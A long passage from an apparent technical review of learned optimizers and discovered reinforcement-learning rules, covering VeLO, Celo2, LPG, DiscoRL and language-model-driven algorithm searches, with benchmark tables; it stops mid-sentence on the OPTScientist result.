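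Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh independently assessed VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, whose settings they had fixed in advance, on four tasks from a later version of the MLCommons benchmark: recognizing photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules.

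The benchmark gives each optimizer a time limit and measures how quickly it reaches a target. Scores range from 0, for an optimizer that never reaches a target or is always much too slow, to 1, for one that is always the fastest.

| Optimizer | Speed on training targets | Speed on validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
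| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Two versions of gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO did poorly on training loss, the quantity its outer loop had minimized, but well on unseen data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that these results are connected. Several of the models overfit when an optimizer drives the training loss as low as possible, so an optimizer that reduces it less can lead to better predictions. VeLO also takes longer per step and so completes fewer steps in the time allowed, which has a similar effect.

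After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on molecules, and there it did not have the lowest loss on unseen data. On photographs, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, but it had the lowest loss on unseen photographs. Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO wins no more consistently than its competitors.

Their other main finding is that VeLO's results depend on how many training steps the user tells it to expect. When they set this number to all the steps that fit into the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on molecules but not on advertisements, and at 75% of that number the results were reversed. They call the number a hyperparameter that needs tuning for each problem, contrary to the claim that VeLO has none.

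The original paper contains part of a reply. In an appendix, Metz and colleagues say the number of steps is the only hyperparameter that VeLO leaves to the user. They estimate that VeLO works well on 90 to 95% of the tasks they tried, name graph networks (the type used for the molecules) as a weak point, and warn that results become unreliable on long runs. They also released a version that combines gradients from several batches to keep the number of steps below 150,000. The photograph task in the Edinburgh study took about 157,000 steps. Rezk and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that all four models consist of parts that VeLO saw in meta-training and that a general-purpose optimizer should cope with them.

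Having to state the length of a run is also less of a burden than it sounds, because Adam and its two relatives in the Edinburgh study reduced their learning rate on a fixed schedule, which needs the same number. The researchers set that number to 75% of a suggested value. In a second test, which counted steps instead of time, VeLO scored zero for training speed, but this makes it look worse than it was. It reached two of the four targets in about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam, and the score appears to cut off at that ratio.

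The two studies disagree on both tasks they share. In the original tests, VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on photographs and fell short on molecules. In the Edinburgh tests, it lost to Adam on photographs and beat it on molecules. The studies used different benchmark versions and Adam settings, so the result for any single task seems to depend heavily on such details, and four tasks are too few to average them out. The Edinburgh study refutes the idea that VeLO is reliably faster than hand-designed optimizers on tasks unlike those in meta-training. It does not test the claim about small tasks similar to those in meta-training, where the evidence for VeLO is strongest.

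### Less compute and a smaller learned part

VeLO's developers used much more meta-training than anyone before them. Later work used very little compute and changed the design instead. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained an optimizer in 24 hours on one graphics processor, using only four tasks. Each task was to train a network with 32 hidden units to classify images of 8 by 8 pixels.

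Celo makes three changes to VeLO. First, the LSTM no longer sets up a tiny network for each tensor. It outputs one number per training step, which scales the update to the whole model, so it serves only as a learned schedule. Second, the outer loop trains the tiny network, then freezes it and trains the schedule. Third, the outer loop distorts every task by rescaling the weights.

This distortion divides each weight by a random number τ before storing it and multiplies it by τ before the model uses it, so the model's initial predictions do not change. But if Adam moves the stored weight by 0.001 and τ = 10, the weight the model uses moves by 0.01. Four tasks thus become many tasks that need different step sizes, and a rule that memorizes one suitable step size no longer scores well. Moudgil and colleagues drew τ from the range 0.001 to 1,000.

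Celo was tested on 17 other tasks, including small transformers and language models. Each competing optimizer's score was the final loss of tuned Adam divided by that optimizer's final loss, averaged over the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme runs.

| Version | Adam's final loss divided by the optimizer's |
|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 |
| Without distorted tasks | 1.07 |
| Adam's formula in place of the tiny network | 1.06 |
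| Without the learned schedule | 0.99 |
| Both parts trained at the same time | 0.89 |

A score of 1.20 corresponds to a loss about 17% below Adam's. Celo also reached Adam's final loss 1.86 times as fast. The tiny network alone is no better than tuned Adam, and the gain appears only when it is combined with the schedule. Training both at once overfits to the four tasks, the same danger Chalmers saw with few tasks in 1990.

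Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo with a smaller copy of VeLO that they retrained on the same four tasks. This copy scored 1.00 on final loss. The comparison shows that Celo's design makes better use of a small budget, but not that Celo beats the original VeLO. The tests lasted 2,000 steps, as long as the longest run in Celo's meta-training, so they don't show whether Celo works for longer training.

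Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *CELO2*, acknowledge that Celo did somewhat worse than VeLO at scale, and they attribute this to Celo's learned schedule. Celo2, the successor to Celo, drops that schedule. The user chooses a learning rate and reduces it over the run, as with AdamW, and the outer loop learns only the tiny network, which now has eight units per layer. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's took 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil and colleagues estimate is about ten times the compute used for the language model GPT-3.

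Celo2 adds several hand-designed steps after the tiny network. It orthogonalizes the update of each weight matrix, an operation from the optimizer Muon that evens out the update's strength across directions. It then divides the update by its root mean square (its typical size), so the network determines only the relative changes within a tensor. Lists of weights, such as thresholds, get ordinary AdamW updates.

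In the largest test, Celo2 remained stable while training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times more than the models in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues say in one place that Celo2 outperformed AdamW and VeLO on this model, and in another that it was competitive with them. On an image task of 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, it matched a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. In most of these tests, Celo2 and AdamW used the best of seven learning rates, while VeLO ran without tuning, as its designers intended.

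The 4.5 hours exclude the work of designing the recipe. Moudgil and colleagues chose the network size, the normalization and other features based on how well a language model with 30 million weights performed. Normalizing the update, for example, reduced that model's loss from 3.96 to 3.81, and leaving out the distorted tasks raised it to 4.42. The tiny network was never meta-trained on text, but they had used text to select its set-up, much as Chen and colleagues used larger tasks to select Lion.

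One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of its tiny network instead of momentum. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. So with the same hand-designed parts, the learned rule worked about as well as momentum in this test. Generalization improved from VeLO to Celo2 while the learned share of the optimizer shrank, which suggests that much of the gain came from leaving fewer decisions to the outer loop.

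### What the networks have learned to do

Researchers can study a learned optimizer from the outside by holding its memory fixed and plotting the step it takes against the gradient it receives. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line through zero whose slope is the learning rate. Familiar techniques change this line in recognizable ways:

- With gradient clipping, the line flattens out at large gradients.
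- Momentum shifts the whole line up or down, so that the weight moves even when the new gradient is zero.
- A learning-rate schedule changes the slope over time, whatever the gradients are.
- Rate adaptation changes the slope in response to the gradients received so far, as Adam does.

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) found momentum, gradient clipping, learning rate schedules and learning rate adaptation in learned optimizers. They regarded the form of rate adaptation as new. The other three are standard methods, which the outer loop rediscovered without anyone programming them in, as the symbolic searches did. But these networks only resemble the standard methods in behaviour, and there is no formula to compare line by line.

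Nobody has analyzed VeLO in this way. Metz and colleagues say that it is currently difficult to understand what VeLO does, and they mainly measured the size of its steps. In three small models, the steps grew rapidly at first and then shrank gradually. Engineers often program this warm-up and decay by hand. VeLO's designers did not, but they did supply the position in the run as an input, so the outer loop discovered the shape of the schedule but not the idea that steps might depend on time.

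VeLO's step sizes also differed between tensors in the same model by up to six orders of magnitude, which none of the hand-designed optimizers examined produced. In runs with stated lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end each time. This fits VeLO's outer loop, which scored only the final loss. Celo, whose outer loop scored the average loss, learned a warm-up followed by repeated rises and falls in step size, and stretched this pattern to the stated length.

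### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is itself a neural network, so it could in principle train its successor, much as programmers have long used compilers to compile their own source code. The outer loop that trained VeLO instead used Adam to adjust its weights. But the meta-training tasks included training small learned optimizers, and Metz and colleagues tested how far this ability extended.

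VeLO got reasonably good results from simple optimizers that each handled a single task. With gradients from evolution strategies, these optimizers matched or beat tuned Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third. With gradients from backpropagation, they matched or beat Adam in all five cases, although training was less stable. None matched NAdamW when it was extensively tuned.

Next, the team used VeLO to train a new optimizer with VeLO's own architecture on a small mixture of tasks. Training diverged when each update used 32 tasks. It was more stable with 128 tasks, which supports the team's guess that noisy gradients were the problem, but the results were still worse than those of well-tuned Adam.

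Finally, they repeated the original meta-training on roughly 4,000 machines, with VeLO in place of Adam in the outer loop. The loss fell at first, and the new optimizer came to match tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks. But training diverged after about 500 steps, and the whole experiment lasted 1.2 days. When they switched to an older architecture, in which the large network passes signals to the small one instead of setting its weights, VeLO made steady progress for three days, but the resulting optimizer was again no better than tuned Adam. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet feasible, because training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO had learned to handle.

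## Discovered rules for reinforcement learning, from LPG to DiscoRL

VeLO did badly when it trained a simulated walker, and reinforcement learning is hard for hand-designed methods too. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts and sometimes receives a reward, but nobody tells it which action was best, and a reward may come hundreds of steps after the action that earned it. The agent needs a policy, a way of choosing actions, that brings a high return. The return is the sum of future rewards, in which a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its size, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Most algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which predicts the return from a state or an action. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which moves a prediction towards a later prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome. In Q-learning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning*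 (2026) presents it, Q(s, a) is the predicted return for taking action a in state s. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the prediction changes by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose Q(s, a) is 5, the reward is 1, the best prediction in the next state is 10, and γ = 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the prediction rises from 5 to 5.5. Over many such updates, news of a distant reward travels backwards from state to state.

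DQN, the best-known deep version of Q-learning, stores Q in a neural network and computes the targets with an older copy of that network. Actor-critic methods such as A2C train a separate policy, and make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had predicted. Researchers worked out these ideas by hand over decades. A search for new rules must either build them in or find substitutes.

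### LPG: learning what to predict

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left the choice of prediction to the outer loop. Their agents output a policy and a list y of 30 numbers, which are positive and add up to 1 but have no assigned meaning. The update rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that goes through 20 steps of an agent's experience from last to first, so what it outputs for an action can depend on what happened afterwards. For each step it receives the reward, a marker for the end of the episode, γ, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a new list ŷ, and the agent's weights θ change in the direction

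Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls y towards ŷ by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. If π̂ were the return minus a predicted value, this would be an ordinary actor-critic method. LPG changes the agent's weights, unlike the recurrent agents of *RL²*, which adapt by changing their activations.

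The outer loop improves the LSTM by backpropagating through the agent's updates, a technique called meta-gradients. It uses a policy gradient, itself a hand-designed reinforcement learning method, to estimate which changes would raise the return. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) points out that memory limits this computation, and Oh and colleagues cut the chain of updates into short windows.

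The designers thus supplied backpropagation, the form of the update and a place for predictions, y, but left the outer loop to determine what those predictions meant and whether they were useful. Training episodes could last up to 2,000 steps, but LPG received only 20 at a time, so a distant reward could influence an early action only through y. This made something like bootstrapping valuable, and LPG already received y for the next state as an input.

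To find out what the predictions represented, Oh and colleagues fixed a policy in an unfamiliar grid world and let LPG train only y. Some entries of y became large near rewards, and these large values spread to neighbouring squares, as true values do. A small network could then compute the true values from y almost as accurately as from a value function trained in the standard way. It could also recover values for shorter horizons, with γ as low as 0.9, which it could not do from the single number a standard value function provides. From two different random starting points, y converged to almost the same result, although nothing in the set-up guaranteed this.

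The regression is less decisive than it looks, because y's 30 numbers can easily encode more than one quantity, and the regression measures what y contains, not how LPG uses it. A more convincing test compares LPG with LPG-V, a variant that has the same outer loop but a conventional value function in place of y. LPG-V did much worse on the training environments, so learning what to predict worked better than using a value function. Learning what to predict was also harder, because LPG's meta-training became unstable when the researchers removed any one of four stabilizing measures, while LPG-V was stable without the regularizers. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) calls such learned predictors "bootstrap functions" and treats them as a generalization of value functions.

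### From grid worlds to Atari

LPG's outer loop used 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids in which an agent collects objects, and five were chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. LPG beat A2C on most of the 15.

LPG then trained agents on Atari games, which were not part of the search, and they scored above human level on 14 of them. It was better than A2C on a few games, such as *Tutankham*, but worse overall, and it learned slowly on *Breakout*. The number of games above human level grew with the number of toy environments in the search, and the chains with delayed rewards helped particularly. Chalmers found the same pattern in a much easier setting. People still had to choose the learning rate and similar settings for Atari by hand.

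Moving from a small grid to a video game is a far greater change than the switch of activation function that made the learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues fail. LPG can probably transfer this far largely because of its inputs. It receives rewards, probabilities and predictions, which have the same format in every environment, and never the image, the identity of the action or the agent's weights.

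### Evolving a loss function

LPG's rule consists of LSTM weights that nobody can read. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a Google Research post about a different approach, criticizes such rules as opaque and specific to one domain, though LPG's Atari results weaken the second criticism. In the work the post describes, a 2021 paper of the same title, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues evolved formulas for the loss that an agent minimizes.

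A candidate is a graph of up to 20 operations, including arithmetic, maxima and complete neural networks. The designers supplied nearly everything else that DQN has: a network that predicts Q, an older copy of that network, a store of past experience, a fixed way of exploring, and Adam. Regularized evolution tested about 20,000 programs in 72 hours on 300 processors. Fitness was the average return over all of training, which rewards fast learning as well as good final performance.

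Starting from random graphs, the search rediscovered the standard loss when it used two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft:

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′)))²

This is exactly DQN's loss, so the match is as close as in Chalmers's experiment. When trained on the pole task alone, the search found the same formula without γ. Both versions reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, so the simpler task evidently didn't require the discount. Finding DQN's loss is less surprising here than it would have been for LPG, because the building blocks included Q, its older copy, γ and an operation that takes a maximum. The standard loss can be built from these in seven operations.

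Starting from DQN instead of random graphs increased the final training score by 40% in a search with five environments. The two new formulas that Co-Reyes and colleagues highlight came from searches of this kind. One of them, DQNReg, adds a single term. If Y stands for the target r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′), the loss is

L = (Q(s, a) − Y)² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

The team attributes the benefit to protection against overestimation. DQN's targets use the largest of several noisy predictions, which tends to make them too high, and the new term pushes Q down. In their measurements, DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values.

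A little algebra suggests another reason. Completing the square gives

L = (Q(s, a) − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1Y − 0.0025

The last two terms do not affect the update, because the agent treats Y as fixed. DQNReg is therefore the same as DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. In a maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit, each action it has tried then looks slightly worse than those it has not, which encourages exploration. This might be why DQNReg solved several test mazes on which the other methods never received any reward. The formula also depends on the units of reward, since subtracting 0.05 per step is a large penalty if rewards are around 0.01 and a negligible one if they are around 100. Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that the constant may need tuning for each environment.

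DQNClipped, the other formula, pushes predictions down only under certain conditions, mostly early in training, and is otherwise the ordinary DQN loss.

The search used only small control tasks and mazes, but DQNReg also did well on four Atari games:

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
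| Boxing | 100 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Bowling | 81 | 40 | 68 | 50 |

Four games are a small sample, and the researchers took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of running them under the same conditions. Still, the result shows that a readable formula found on tiny tasks can work on images.

### Discovered Policy Optimisation

A still narrower search replaced one term of PPO, a widely used method that updates its policy several times on the same batch of experience. The policy must not move too far from the one that collected the data, so PPO penalizes large changes. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average. PPO in effect maximizes ρA − D, where

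D = max(0, (ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A)

and clip limits ρ to the given range. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, an action that becomes 1.5 times as likely has a penalty of 0.3. The total is 1.2, the same as at ρ = 1.2, so a bigger change brings no further gain.

Mirror Learning theory gives guarantees for any penalty D that is never negative, and that has zero value and zero slope when the policy has not changed. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a search for a better D within these limits. A small neural network computed the penalty, and evolution strategies adjusted its weights according to how well a policy performed at the end of training. The network had no constant terms, received only combinations of ρ and A that are zero at ρ = 1, and could not output a negative value. Everything else, including the policy's architecture and the settings, came from an existing version of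 PPO. The team ran the search in Brax, a physics simulator fast enough to train hundreds of agents per minute.

The resulting rule, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), was still a neural network. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a short formula that captures its main features, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). They report state-of-the-art performance in Brax. People also simplified Lion, but Lion was already a program, whereas the formula for DPO had to be worked out from a network's behaviour. The search had little freedom because it could change only the shape of a penalty, and the theory had already ruled out the worst shapes.

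### Comparing ways to search

These projects differ in both what they search for and how they search, so it is hard to tell which choice mattered. Goldie and colleagues therefore applied several search methods to the same set of learned components, which included LPO, LPG and OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning. OPEN takes inputs related to difficulties that VeLO was not designed for, such as units that have stopped responding, and adds some randomness to its updates to encourage exploration.

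Each component started as a neural network trained by evolution strategies or, for LPG, by meta-gradients. Goldie and colleagues then tried to improve it by distillation, which trains a second network, either the same size or half as wide, to imitate the first. This sometimes improved performance, and they recommend trying it because the imitation uses artificial inputs and so requires no additional experience. Distillation into formulas, an automated version of the step from LPO to DPO, did not work well for rules with a memory or many inputs.

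Another option was to ask a language model for new rules, which took tens of trials instead of thousands but needed a good algorithm to start from. The comparison left out evolving programs, the kind of search that found Lion. Each program performs different computations, so a graphics processor cannot easily run many of them at once, and simulating environments takes a lot of computation. Co-Reyes and colleagues did search 20,000 programs, but on tasks small enough for ordinary processors. The recommendations therefore apply to methods that are practical on modern hardware, and what a larger search over programs might find remains an open question.

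### DiscoRL: a population of agents on real benchmarks

LPG's Atari scores improved as its set of toy environments grew, and Google DeepMind eventually ran the search on the Atari games themselves. Junhyuk Oh, who had led the LPG work, was also first author of the paper that presented the result as DiscoRL in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

As with LPG, a neural network, now called the meta-network, receives an agent's experience and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The outer loop works as follows:

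1. Each agent in a large population plays in its own environment, and all agents share one meta-network.
2. The meta-network turns the recent actions, rewards and predictions into targets.
3. Each agent uses backpropagation to move its outputs towards the targets.
4. The agents play again, which gives an estimate of how well they now perform.
5. Backpropagation through the agents' updates gives a meta-gradient, which indicates how to change the meta-network so that agents perform better.

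The meta-network starts with random weights, so it begins as a random update rule. The system ran hundreds of agents in parallel, and much of the engineering went into reducing the memory that the meta-gradients need. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent attempt to use the same method, reports that each agent in the original ran for between 20 and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. It also reports that the search on Atari needed about 600 million steps per game to reach its best rule, or 34 billion across 57 games.

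DiscoRL's agents make conventional predictions as well as ones with no preset meaning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an analysis of the released rule, describes an action-value output that learns from a temporal-difference target, the type of bootstrapped target used in Q-learning. DiscoRL's search could therefore use value functions from the start, whereas LPG's had to find a substitute. As is usual, the rule sets the targets, and backpropagation and an optimizer compute the weight changes. DiscoRL is better evidence that search can improve on known methods than that it can rediscover the ideas behind them.

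The team discovered two rules. They found Disco57 on the 57 standard Atari games, and Disco103 on those games plus ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks), for a total of 103 environments. According to Gaspard, the Disco103 search ran on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 170 core-months. VeLO needed about 4,000 TPU-months, so DiscoRL used much less compute, even if the chips are not strictly comparable.

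Disco57 had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article. On the usual scale, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, this means that a typical agent improved on random play by almost 14 times as much as a human did.

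The agents that earned this score started from scratch, but the rule that trained them had been optimized on the same 57 games. By the standard applied to Chalmers's rules, this is a score on the search tasks. The comparison with hand-designed rules is fairer than that suggests, because people also developed many of those rules on Atari over several years. Still, the score is little evidence of how well the rule would work on new kinds of task.

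The better evidence for generalization comes from environments that the search did not use. For Disco57 these were ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and for Disco103 they were only the last three. Oh and colleagues report results that match or exceed the state of the art on several of these benchmarks, even where the observations and actions were very different from those in the search. The rule improved with more environments, more varied environments and more experience in the search.

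DiscoRL also worked for agents that were much larger, and trained on much more data, than those in the search, whereas VeLO broke down on large models. A likely reason is that VeLO computes the change to every weight, so the model's size affects it directly, while DiscoRL's rule deals only with the agent's outputs.

LPG's open-ended predictions resembled values. DiscoRL's agents already had value predictions, and Oh and colleagues found that the agents' extra predictions picked up information about upcoming large rewards and the policy's future entropy, meaning how undecided the agent is about to be. An agent trained by such a rule works towards targets that no person wrote, which is why these rules come up in the debate about inner objectives. Luo points out that this analysis concerned Disco57, so less is known about what the predictions mean under Disco103.

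### How Disco103 uses its memory

DeepMind published the weights of Disco103, so outsiders can examine the rule directly. Luo studied its memory, a recurrent part of the meta-network that carries information from one update to the next throughout an agent's life. Luo ran Disco103 on small games with this memory working normally, and again with it reset to zero after every update.

In Catch, where the player moves a paddle to meet a falling ball, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant. This does not change which behaviour is best, but it changes the size of every number the rule receives. Disco103 scored at least 80% of the possible maximum for constants between 0.001 and 1,000 when its memory was working, but only between 1 and 1,000 when its memory was reset. The outer loop had thus produced a rule that uses experience to adjust to small rewards. DQNReg cannot do this because its constant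 is fixed at 0.1. In a simplified *Breakout*, however, Disco103 coped with all five reward scales even without its memory, so the effect depends on the game.

Luo also gave an agent playing for tiny rewards the memory of one that had played for huge rewards. The agent scored 0.53 on average when the memory could keep changing, but 0.02 when the memory was reset to the donor's version after every update. Memories from agents with matching rewards gave about 0.9 in both cases. The memory contains information about past conditions, and the rule can partly recover from wrong information if it can revise the memory.

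When Luo reversed the effect of the actions in Catch halfway through training, Disco103 recovered far better than DQN, but this advantage came from a difference in how much past experience each method could store and learn from. With equal storage capacities, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied the stores at the moment of the switch.

Disco103 also explored no better than DQN and A2C. In DeepSea, a test where the reward is harder to find as depth increases, all three solved most runs up to a depth of 12. These environments are simple and the agents are small, so the results do not contradict the Atari scores, but they show that a rule can lead on a benchmark without being better at every part of learning.

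### Discovery on random games

Gaspard used DiscoRL's procedure but replaced its human-designed games with random neural networks. Each network computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Half of the reward depends on whether the action matches a fixed random strategy, and the other half is a random score for the new state. Gaspard kept sixteen games in which an established algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns of actions. The search took about 616 hours of GPU time and 225 million steps, about 1/150 as many steps as the search for Disco57.

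The resulting rule, GREMLIN, trained better agents than the same network with its initial random weights on all 26 games tested. Six of these were human-designed, and the table gives the average score of five agents on each after 4 million steps:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
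| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN learned something that carries over, but DQN beat it on every game in the table. The gains were also unreliable. On *Space Invaders*, three GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule. There was only one search, and a second might give quite different results.

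Disco103 itself beat DQN on only two of the six games. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the console's memory instead of images, and they trained for far fewer steps than DeepMind's. Disco103 was developed for large agents that learn from images over a long time, and it does not seem to keep its advantage with small agents and short training.

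## Language models as the source of candidate algorithms

Most of the searches so far changed their candidates at random or followed an estimated gradient. Random edits ruin most programs, which is why AutoML-Zero had to score so many of them. A language model usually writes code that runs and can replace a whole mechanism in one step, so the search needs far fewer candidates, and each can be a complete training procedure. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, made the approach well known by finding new mathematical constructions and algorithms. The drawback is that a language model's training data include the literature on the algorithms it is supposed to discover.

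### A rewrite in place of a random mutation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, use a simple version of the loop:

1. Start with a population of working candidates and their scores.
2. Pick parents from the top fifth, favouring higher scores.
3. Put the parents into a prompt with the task description, and have the model write new candidates.
4. Run and score the new candidates. Those that do not work score zero.
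5. Remove duplicates, keep the best candidates and repeat.

The model's weights stay fixed, so the population and the prompts hold everything that a run finds out.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning short tours between cities and packing items into bins, and collected 72,000 candidates. The successful runs made frequent small improvements to candidates that were already good. A model that produced more unusual candidates did not reach better final scores. None of the tasks was to design a learning algorithm, but if the pattern carries over, language models are better at refining a known learning rule than at finding a very different one.

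### Reinforcement learning without value functions

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to steer the search away from known rules. They adapted REvolve, a system that evolves reward functions, to evolve update rules instead. Each candidate is a Python class with a loss function, and it may create extra networks and keep its own memory. The policy network (two layers of 256 units), the Adam optimizer and the amount of experience are the same for every candidate. The prompts forbid actor-critic methods, bootstrapped targets and temporal-difference errors, which rules out DQN, A2C and most related algorithms.

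The search keeps separate populations, called islands. In 65% of cases the model rewrites one major component of a program, guided by that program's training statistics and error messages. In the other 35% it combines two programs, and the second parent is chosen by giving equal weight to its fitness and to how much its source code differs from the first parent's. A new program replaces the worst one on its island if it scores at least the island's average.

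Measuring fitness takes a lot of computation. Each candidate is used to train agents on five standard control tasks with five random seeds each, or 25 training runs. The score for a task is the best return at any point in training, averaged over the seeds and rescaled to between 0 and 1. A search has 10 generations with 24 new candidates per island, so each island tests 240 programs. The number of islands is not given. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The search that produced Lion scored far more programs, though on quite different tasks.

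Sygkounas and colleagues ran the search twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus. The best rules reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 but only 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude, so they analysed only the best rule from each GPT-5.2 run.

The winner that they examined most closely, CG-FPD, trains a model that predicts what will happen after an action, and uses it to plan. At each update, it samples many short sequences of actions, plays them out in the model and scores each by its predicted rewards and its chance of survival. It then samples new sequences near the best ones. The policy learns to imitate a weighted average of the first actions:

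a_teach = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(Sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ/τ)

Here Sᵢ is the score of sequence i, aᵢ is its first action, and τ determines how strongly the average favours the best sequences. Suppose two sequences score 2 and 1 with τ = 1, and their first actions are 0.5 and −0.5. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the policy moves towards 0.23. The other winner, DF-CWP-CP, also learns a model of the environment, but it improves the policy by backpropagating through short imagined episodes and gives less weight to low-confidence predictions.

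The baselines were PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The table gives each rule's highest return, averaged over seeds. The search did not use the last five tasks.

| Task | Best baseline | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (three tied) | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
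| Acrobot | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 (three tied) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

On the unseen tasks, both rules clearly win on Swimmer, tie on the pendulum and lose to the best baseline on the other three. That is respectable for rules without a value function, but the comparison favours them. After the search, Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the constants of each evolved rule for each task, within ranges that a language model proposed. They describe no such tuning for the baselines. Scoring each rule at its best moment in training also hides the fact that the evolved rules often lost performance before training ended.

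One experiment restored a forbidden component by giving CG-FPD's planner a learned estimate of the final state's value. Peak returns fell on all three reported tasks (from −105.8 to −122.1 on MountainCar, for example), although results varied less between seeds. CG-FPD therefore does not seem to need a value function, at least on these tasks.

### Optimizer programs in a typed language

In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for optimizers for language models. Candidates are short programs written in a special-purpose language, rather than free-form Python, and the language distinguishes numbers, vectors and matrices. Before training starts, a compiler rejects programs that make no sense, such as one that applies a matrix operation to a vector.

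The language includes running averages, signs, normalization and matrix operations, so short programs can express Adam and relatives of Lion. It can also express Muon, which was out of reach of the symbolic search behind Lion. A simplified Muon takes two lines:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

update = polar(m)

The function polar is the orthogonalizing step that Celo2 also took from Muon. The designers supplied it, so the search did not have to find Muon's main idea.

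A language model plays four roles in the search. The Theorist proposes a hypothesis based on earlier results, the Designer turns it into several programs, the Engineer compiles and tests them, and the Reviewer scores them. If the search stalls, it can add small new operations to the language the programs are written in, such as a smooth blend of two updates.

Candidate algorithms train transformers of 50, 96, 201 and 514 million weights in turn. Each candidate's fitness score combines validation loss with credit for novelty and for good performance across sizes, minus a penalty for memory use and instability. Li and colleagues do not report how many candidates they tested. They chose the winner in a longer run with a model of 1.1 billion weights.

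The winner, RS-MR, extends Muon:

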